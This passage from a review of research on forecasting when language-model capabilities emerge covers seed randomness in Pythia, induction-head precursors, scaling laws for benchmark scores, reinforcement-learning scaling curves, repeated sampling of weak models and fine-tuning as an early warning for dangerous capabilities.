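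The researchers couldn't afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they approximated this by resetting parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They set its last attention layer and its output layer to random values in 80 different ways, then trained each version on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 versions scored around 25 percent or better. A model three times the size consistently reached the guessing level with the 10 percent mixture.

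Chance mainly determined whether a version relearned how to answer in the required format, which is a modest skill. Resetting two layers is also a much smaller disturbance than training from scratch. The experiment shows that two clusters can occur in a real language model, but not how often they occur in ordinary pretraining. Monitoring the training loss would not have revealed the two kinds of run, because the versions' losses formed a single smooth cluster.

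If half of all training runs at a given size would produce a model that can break into networks, a developer whose model fails a test for that skill gets little reassurance about the next model built to the same recipe. Even a perfect forecaster who knew only the recipe could do no better than give the next model a 50 percent chance of learning the skill.

### Ten versions of Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same randomness in complete pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released many saved copies from each run. The researchers used five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and ten seeds of each. They gave every model a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and counted the skill as present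 once the missing number was the model's most probable next token.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Those that succeeded learned it at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right number stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The copies are mostly 1,000 training steps apart, though, so a rise over several hundred steps would look just as sudden.

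To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers then took the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier positions) from the first copy that had the skill and imposed them on the copy just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. Two of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied, much as in Olsson's account.

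This is good evidence that the earlier copy lacked little except attention to the right parts of the prompt. It is weaker evidence about which heads matter, because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they were testing. The sets of important heads for different prompts of the same type overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for random sets. The model also learned to complete different prompts at different times, so the researchers based each result on a single prompt.

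Baherwani and colleagues studied what makes an attention pattern hard to learn by training small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern. In one task, each cell in a row changed according to a rule that depended only on the cell and its neighbours. With 512 cells in a row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, the period without progress shrank to about 100 steps.

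Giving a network more heads also helped. The researchers suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so a model with many heads is more likely to find it early. This conjecture would explain why larger models learn the pattern faster and more reliably. But in Barak's parity task, widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, which one would not expect from many independent searches.

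### What the training configuration fixes

With so much left to chance, it is surprising how well a formula can predict the arrival of induction heads before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of texts the model processes before each update of its parameters) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text). The heads began to form after a number of updates close to

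U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the heads are predicted to appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size makes them appear after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The researchers trained models with three seeds for each of six configurations, and the seeds gave similar results.

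The data also mattered. The heads never formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, and in artificial text they formed only if pairs of tokens recurred often and reliably enough. In natural text, the heads formed sooner with longer contexts, perhaps partly because longer contexts contain more repeated pairs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a simplified setting, where the time the heads took to form grew with the square of the context length. The two results are compatible if a longer context makes the right token harder to find but, in ordinary text, also provides more repeated pairs to learn from.

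Aoyama's result is harder to reconcile with Pythia, where models trained from some seeds never learned to copy a string of numbers and larger models learned faster. But the two skills differ in difficulty. Induction heads are easy enough that every model with two layers and suitable data acquires them, and the configuration determines when. Copying the numbers was near the limit of what the smallest Pythia models could learn, so the seed could determine whether they learned it at all. If this is right, chance will matter most for skills that a model can only just acquire, which are the ones developers most want to forecast.

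### Forecasting a single run

A formula based only on a model's configuration predicts the same emergence time for every seed. Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) tried to predict the differences between seeds by monitoring each model during training. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings. Howe counted induction as emerged once repetition lowered a model's loss on random sequences by at least 2, which makes the right token about seven times as probable. Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

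The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a score for the previous-token head crossed 0.10. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the steps taken to acquire induction.

A rule based on the training loss achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe argues for always reporting the lead with the correlation, because the correlation alone would have made the two rules look equally good. The model's earlier attempts at copying contained no information about when the jump would happen.

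Howe used half the models to set a margin of error for forecasts based on the precursor. For each of the other 15, the event fell within that margin, which was 150 steps either side of the forecast. Someone who knew the overall range and predicted its midpoint for every model would have been wrong by at most 875 steps.

A rule can also look good because someone adjusted it to fit. Howe therefore fixed the rule in a public repository before training new models on which to test it:

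| Test | Events inside the forecast window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The false alarms come from models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, either by removing all repetition from the training text or by using a single layer. Few studies of early warnings include such models, so most can't report a false-alarm rate.

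Howe then built a language to make the rule fail. The next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even to a model blocked from learning induction. The rule raised a false alarm on all ten blocked models. Howe fixed this by requiring both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying. The combined alarm gave no false alarms, and for the ten models that did learn induction, it perfectly predicted the order in which they learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked models. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

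The lead of 975 steps did not stay fixed either. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) made the gap between the alarm and emergence 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had nearly the same effect. The alarm did come at a roughly constant proportion of the time to emergence. Across 80 runs, the median was 0.84 and every value was between 0.74 and 0.90. Emergence should therefore come at about 1.19 times the alarm time. Howe fixed a window of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, then trained five models at a new learning rate. In all five, emergence fell inside the window.

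This version works across more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the window runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That window is almost as wide as the spread among the original 30 models, so within one configuration this version adds little to a forecast that ignores the precursor. Nobody yet knows why the proportion is 0.84, or whether it is the same for other capabilities.

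### From two layers to a frontier model

The order of events, at least, holds in real language models. Howe examined saved copies from Pythia and from two generations of OLMo, another open family, and found that the previous-token head appeared before induction in all three. In the five Pythia runs, induction was absent at 1.07 billion tokens and present at 2.1 billion. Aoyama's formula predicts about 0.8 billion for Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each. This is roughly right, but a formula can correlate highly with results across a huge range of configurations and still have a sizeable error for any one of them.

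These copies can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds. Howe says this is because there is only one run per configuration, but Baherwani and colleagues had ten seeds of each Pythia size. The spacing of the copies is harder to fix, because the whole transition falls between two of them. Skills that appear later and at more varied times, such as copying the string of numbers, would make a better test if someone could find a precursor for them.

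Finding precursors is the main obstacle. Howe knew what to watch because other researchers had spent years analyzing induction heads. Nobody has a comparable account of the capabilities that worry developers, such as breaking into computer networks. The language designed to make the rule fail also shows that finding one part of the mechanism isn't enough, because a model may develop that part for some other purpose.

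Calibration is another difficulty. Howe's forecasts depended on dozens of runs, including some that could not learn the skill. Frontier developers rarely train the same large model twice, let alone a version deliberately made unable to learn a skill. They could calibrate a rule on small models and hope that it transfers to large ones, but it may not. In Howe's experiments on grokking, a forecaster tuned to avoid false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under familiar conditions and none once Howe changed the training method, as developers do with almost every model.

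The evidence is also thin. It covers one capability, mostly in two-layer models, and comes from a single author using one graphics card. Howe fixed the predictions in advance and reports many that failed, which makes the successes more credible, but no outside body held a copy of them. A replication by another group would be more informative than further tests by Howe.

Suppose all of this worked and the proportion of 0.84 held for a dangerous capability in a frontier model. If the capability would appear on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 51. Nine days is enough to pause the run, or to save copies of the model more often and test them. But a developer that must first build new safeguards needs the warning before the run begins.

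## Forecasting large models from small ones

Before a large training run, a developer has only smaller models to learn from. Scaling laws fitted to those models predict the larger model's pretraining loss well. Test scores are harder to forecast. Researchers have tried predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, and they have also tried predicting the score directly from compute.

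### Through the loss or straight from compute

The two-step method first predicts the large model's loss with the scaling law L(C) = L₀ + a·C⁻ᵇ. A second formula then turns the loss into a score. For a multiple-choice test with four options, this could be an S-shaped curve such as

A = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20(L − 2.0)))

Here A is accuracy, and the constants are invented. A model with a high loss does no better than guessing, a model with a low loss gets almost everything right, and the curve is steepest at a loss of 2.0. With the constants from the earlier example of the scaling law (L₀ = 1.5, a = 1, b = 0.1), the two steps give:

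| Compute (operations) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.50 | 25% |
| 10²³ | 2.29 | 25% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.13 | 30% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.00 | 62% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.90 | 91% |

Small errors in the first step become large ones in the second. If the developer predicts a loss of 2.0, it will forecast an accuracy of 63 percent. If the loss turns out to be 1 percent lower, at 1.98, the model will score 70 percent. If it is 1 percent higher, at 2.02, the model will score 55 percent.

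The second step is also hard to fit, because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where the bend will come. A developer whose largest model used 10²³ operations has data only from the flat part.

The direct method skips the loss. The power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy is, in slightly different letters,

−ln Q = K·C⁻ᵐ

where Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper 1, and K and m are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that m is 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A model that starts at 1 percent will then go to 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 percent with successive tenfold increases. This curve is S-shaped too, but it has only two constants to fit.

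Krajewski and colleagues fitted each method to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next. That is plausible, but the two-step formulas also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so a poor choice of formula may explain part of the difference.

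Other researchers keep an intermediate measurement but replace the average loss with a more informative one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the score of one model, OLMo-3-7B, on the ARC Challenge science questions during its own training. Two formulas based on loss had typical errors of 13 and 7 points, while one based on a different proxy had an error of 2. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, trained on the records of open models to predict later scores from earlier ones and from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped formulas.

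### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made before GPT-4 had finished training. One was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate.

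The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python programs. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, with a power law much like Krajewski's. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

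The omission of the hardest problems matters more than the error on the easiest. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore shows that success grows predictably on problems that small models sometimes solve, but not what happens on problems they never solve, where a new capability would appear.

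The average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the benchmark score. Suppose a model solves one problem 1 percent of the time and another 81 percent of the time, for an average pass rate of 41 percent. A model that solves each problem 9 percent of the time has the same average logarithm, but its average pass rate is 9 percent.

OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly forecast a further decline.

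*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method to forecast the benchmark score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta first related compute to the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, which reflects the skill being tested more closely than the loss on ordinary text does. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the model's score.

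For the second step, Meta also used models from its previous generation, Llama 2, which had used far more compute than the small ones. This is a sensible way to locate the bend in the curve, but it works only for capabilities that some earlier model already has. The method also needs a known correct answer whose probability one can measure. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what to measure instead when a model has to write a program.

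### Why later studies disagree

A few successful forecasts don't show how often forecasting works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found reliable scaling. After they applied a simple transformation to the loss, performance closely followed a straight line on 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

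Details of the set-up could change the result. Two groups had trained models on the same body of web text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One group's scores rose cleanly as the loss fell, while the other's changed direction. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared two training corpora using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One corpus looked better than the other when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

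Krajewski and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their direct law worked on all 12 of their benchmarks, but they had avoided most of the problems that Lourie and colleagues describe. They trained every model themselves with one recipe and data mixture and, for the main result, 20 training tokens per parameter. They also chose popular benchmarks and excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores are noisy. When they trained on web text alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so there was no improvement for the law to describe.

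The two studies also count success differently. A task whose scores stay flat and then rise sharply fails Lourie's test of straightness, but Krajewski's formula can fit some curves of that shape. The 39 percent is therefore roughly the chance that a task picked from an existing collection will follow one particular formula without special preparation, not the chance that a careful forecast will succeed.

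Krajewski's conditions are more relevant to a developer that controls its own recipe, but a 6.7-fold range of compute is short. GPT-3's jump in addition came with about a 13-fold increase in compute, and OpenAI's code forecast spanned a factor of at least 1,000. The direct law also did worst on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it missed by 5.6 points. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. A developer can't know that amount in advance for a capability that no model yet has.

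### Forecasting the best attainable score

A developer worried about a dangerous capability needs to know the best performance anyone could get out of a model, rather than the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered six benchmark scores for each of about 5,000 models and tested over 2,000 more themselves. Many of the models are variants that different people made by further training the same pretrained model.

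For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that should have 98 percent of models below it at any amount of pretraining compute. To place the curve that high, they weighted models above it 49 times as heavily as models the same distance below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve is at 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

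They then fitted curves to the models of one period and checked them against those of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98. Even a two-point error is significant, because if only 96 percent are below the curve, twice as many models exceed it as should. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, and the S-shaped curve reduced this only to 2.2.

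The check also covered only the compute range that both periods shared, so it tests whether newer models do better than older ones with the same compute, not whether the curve holds for models larger than any yet trained.

The curve for mathematics kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the best attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. A developer who had treated the first figure as an upper limit would have badly underestimated later models. This approach suits benchmarks on which new training methods make little difference, but dangerous capabilities may well improve with new methods, as mathematics did.

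### Forecasting scores in reinforcement learning

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 concerned pretraining. Reinforcement learning lacked a comparable method until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed another S-shaped curve. In slightly different letters, it is

R(C) = R₀ + (H − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ˢ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after the developer has used compute C for reinforcement learning. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling H. M is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and s determines how steep the rise is.

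The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and continued the run to 100,000. The later results followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

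A forecast applies only to the training method it was made for, because the ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues computed the network's final layer at higher numerical precision, and the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better early in training also had lower ceilings.

Estimating the ceiling takes a long training run. For example, one model with s = 1 might gain at most 40 points and reach half of that gain at 40 units of compute, while another with s = 1 might gain at most 80 points and reach half at 80 units. After 4 units, they would have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, a difference no realistic test could detect. After 400 units, they would have gained 36 and 67. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a straight line for the early part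 of the curve, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

A straight line has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both formulas in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), using two runs that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 training steps, then checked the forecasts up to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both formulas predicted performance reliably in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Khatri's tests had mostly covered the kind of problem the model was training on, where forecasting is easiest.

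Shen and colleagues also connected reinforcement learning to pretraining. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles for some of them. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better on the puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99 at the highest compute). Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The formula that combines these findings is

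score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where f is a fitted curve, C is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The rate of improvement g grows with the amount of pretraining data and, less strongly, with model size. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters that learned mathematics. This is a two-step forecast with an extra term, and the extra term helps explain how GPT-4o and o3 could have about the same pretraining loss but very different capabilities.

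The longest extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Agents' average scores were hard to extrapolate, and in Craftax the forecast failed badly. The researchers therefore compared agents in pairs, counting a win for whichever scored higher on the same level, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

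Elo rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. At ten times the compute used for fitting, the forecasts were off by about 40 rating points, too high for one game and too low for the other. At a hundred times, both were about 80 points too high. An agent with the forecast rating would have beaten the real one 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the forecast had been exact. That is a good result for extrapolating so far, but an Elo rating measures an agent's strength relative to other agents and doesn't show what it can do.

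An upward trend in overall performance can hide the gain or loss of particular skills. In the game Craftax, agents first got better at fighting enemies. With about three times the compute, they learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward, and largely stopped fighting. Their overall performance kept improving through this change. For a while, a smaller network did better than a larger one, probably because the agents were replacing one skill with another and did not need capacity for both.

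### New capabilities or higher scores

None of these reinforcement learning studies forecast when a model would first solve a kind of problem it had always failed. Khatri's curve describes one average over 1,000 problems. If the average rises from 50 to 60 percent, the model may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve, or it may have learned to solve 100 new ones.

The way the training works supports the first explanation. In Khatri's set-up, the model attempted each problem 16 times, and the algorithm reinforced attempts that did better than the average of the 16. If all 16 fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it learns from it only 1.6 percent of the times the problem comes up, though what it learns from other problems can still help it solve this one.

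Researchers test for new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable, it would raise the score for a single attempt but not the share of problems the model solves at least once in, say, 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues mostly found this pattern, especially in mathematics, where the share solved in many attempts often fell. An exception was BoxNet, a planning task on which the model trained on mathematics improved from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with a single attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

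Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the model's answers before and after training. About 13 percent of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that a model uses 5 percent of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44 percent of the time, so many of these strategies were probably rare rather than new. They also prove, for a simplified model, that training can increase the number of problems the model solves when given many attempts merely by making rare strategies more common.

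Researchers can examine the effect of reinforcement learning more closely in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead.

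Evidence suggests that reinforcement learning often turns rare successes into common ones. This would look like the emergence of a capability to a developer that tests each model with only a few attempts. The developer could not predict this change for a particular skill from a curve fitted to average scores, even if the average followed the forecast perfectly.

### How better data and methods shift the curve

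All these forecasts assume that the large model will use the same recipe as the small ones, but recipes improve. Patel and Han (2026) measured by how much in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose a published model design and a public collection of training text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

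With the 2025 data, a model needed one-twelfth of the compute to reach the same score as with the 2019 data. Improvements in model design reduced the compute by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44. In the invented example at the start of this section, an improvement equivalent to 44 times the compute would raise the score at 10²⁵ operations from 62 percent to 97 percent. Someone forecasting from the old curve would have missed almost the entire rise, even with correct mathematics.

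Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design matters little. Much of the work on design made very large training runs possible, and small experiments can't measure that. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

If they are right, a developer can't fully correct its forecast by training a new series of small models on the better data. The small models would gain more from the change than the large one, and the new forecast would be too high.

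## Detecting a capability in models that still fail the test

To forecast a capability, a developer needs to distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from one that never solves it. Ordinary tests rarely show the difference, so researchers have tried giving weak models far more attempts, training them briefly on the task, and looking at easy and hard questions separately.

### Counting rare successes

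Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same problem produce different answers. The share of correct answers estimates the model's success rate. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 attempts yield about 10 successes, with a standard deviation of about 3 (√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999)).

| True success rate | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
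|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1 ± 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10 ± 3 |
| 1% | 37% | 100 ± 10 |

The models in the first two rows look the same after 100 attempts but are easy to tell apart after 10,000. Even zero successes in 10,000 attempts would only limit how high the true success rate could plausibly be.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a forecasting method. They let each model attempt a problem until it had succeeded once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divided the successes by the attempts. They then fitted a formula of the same shape as Krajewski's,

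−ln P = c·N⁻ᵈ

where P is the success rate, N the number of parameters, and c and d constants for the task. Models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters supplied the data for predicting a model with 2.4 billion. The researchers fitted either one curve to a whole benchmark or a separate curve to each problem, with help from the loss on the correct answer where successes were too rare.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
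|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the actual rate, but this was probably luck, since the same method was off by 19 percent on the film task. The forecasts also didn't extrapolate far. The researchers trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model took only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

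Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimates. If the true success rate is 0.1 percent, one run in 1,000 succeeds on its first attempt and gives an estimate of 100 percent. Early successes like these raise the average estimate to 0.7 percent. Waiting for a second success lowers the average to 0.2 percent, which is still twice the true rate. Using a fixed number of attempts avoids this bias.

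The formula failed on eight tasks in which a model must follow an unusual pattern given in its prompt. On five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task. One that hardly works in small models may improve faster with size and eventually produce most of the successes. A curve fitted to small models would then describe the wrong mechanism. They call their test of this idea superficial. But they also prove that if a task required several steps that each followed the formula, progress would slow down, so needing several steps can't explain the acceleration.

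Counting successes works only on tests where guessing almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25 percent, and it takes about 190,000 attempts to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points. Even then, a slight preference for the letter that happens to be correct could be mistaken for knowledge.

### Larger models and more attempts

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested repeated sampling over a much wider range. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They then set aside the largest model's results and tried to predict them from the smaller models' results.

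On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. Within the factor of 100, forecasts of the logarithm of the success rate were typically off by about 10 percent. For a success rate of 1 percent, the forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of 1.6.

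The researchers also tried a formula that predicts success from the probability a model gives to a reference solution. On GSM8K, the formula's constants hardly changed even when the researchers fitted it to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall, and on MATH one of the constants was stable over only a factor of 100 in compute. To use the formula, a developer would also have to forecast the probability that the target model will give to the reference solution.

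Evaluators sometimes need to predict how often the same model would succeed with many more attempts, as an attacker might make. The average success rate isn't enough to predict this. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt will solve nearly all of them within 1,000 attempts at each. Another model could have the same average because it always solves 1 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts won't help.

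In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how success rates vary across problems and use most of their attempts on the hardest ones. They tested this method on programming, mathematics and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were the most accurate of the methods compared, while a common method that extends a straight line on logarithmic axes sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. They could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000. They also assume that attempts are independent, so their method does not cover a model that learns from its failed attempts.

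### Agents and long tasks

That exclusion matters for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating a computer. Agents can react to errors, and each attempt may take hours, so running 10,000 attempts is rarely practical. Ordinary scores can be as uninformative for agents as they are on simpler tasks. On *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, five of eight agents completed none, while people completed 83 percent.

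In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed splitting a task into steps, starting the agent from a prepared position at each step, and combining the success rates. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each 10 percent of the time. It will complete the whole task once in 10,000 attempts on average, but 100 attempts at each step will produce about ten successes each.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this method reduced random error but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, because its assumptions were too restrictive. For example, an agent gets no credit for finding a way around one of the steps. A related method, in which a human expert guides the agent, underestimated success even more severely on every task. When a capability is dangerous, underestimating it is worse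 than overestimating it.

If the agent fails at every step, how much the result rules out depends on whether a failure in real use sends the agent back to the start. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that has failed ten times at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, we can be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If it keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared positions, and the test can't check that assumption.

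### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning shifts the jump in scores towards weaker models, and that more examples shift it further. A developer can therefore fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, measure where the jump occurs, and extrapolate to predict where it would occur without fine-tuning.

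The researchers describe the jump as a flat line followed by a rising one:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, B the score from guessing, A the steepness of the rise, and E the loss at which the rise begins. Their emergence law describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)ᵃ + C

where k, a and C are fitted constants. In an invented case, the rise begins at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.1 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. The law would then put it at 1.9 for ten examples. The researchers treat this as the forecast for a model that has had no fine-tuning but sees ten examples in its prompt.

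They fitted the law to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all from the open OpenLLaMA family. The forecasts succeeded on all four benchmarks, meaning they predicted E to within 0.1. They then removed the strongest copies from the fit to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

| Benchmark | Compute at the jump, relative to the strongest model in the fit |
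|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from weaker models failed. On MMLU, no forecast succeeded without a model trained on about 10²² operations, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded. The standard of 0.1 may also be generous, because lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 took ten times the compute in the invented scaling law used earlier. Many of the actual errors, however, were much smaller than 0.1. The researchers write that high-stakes decisions may need forecasts made much further ahead.

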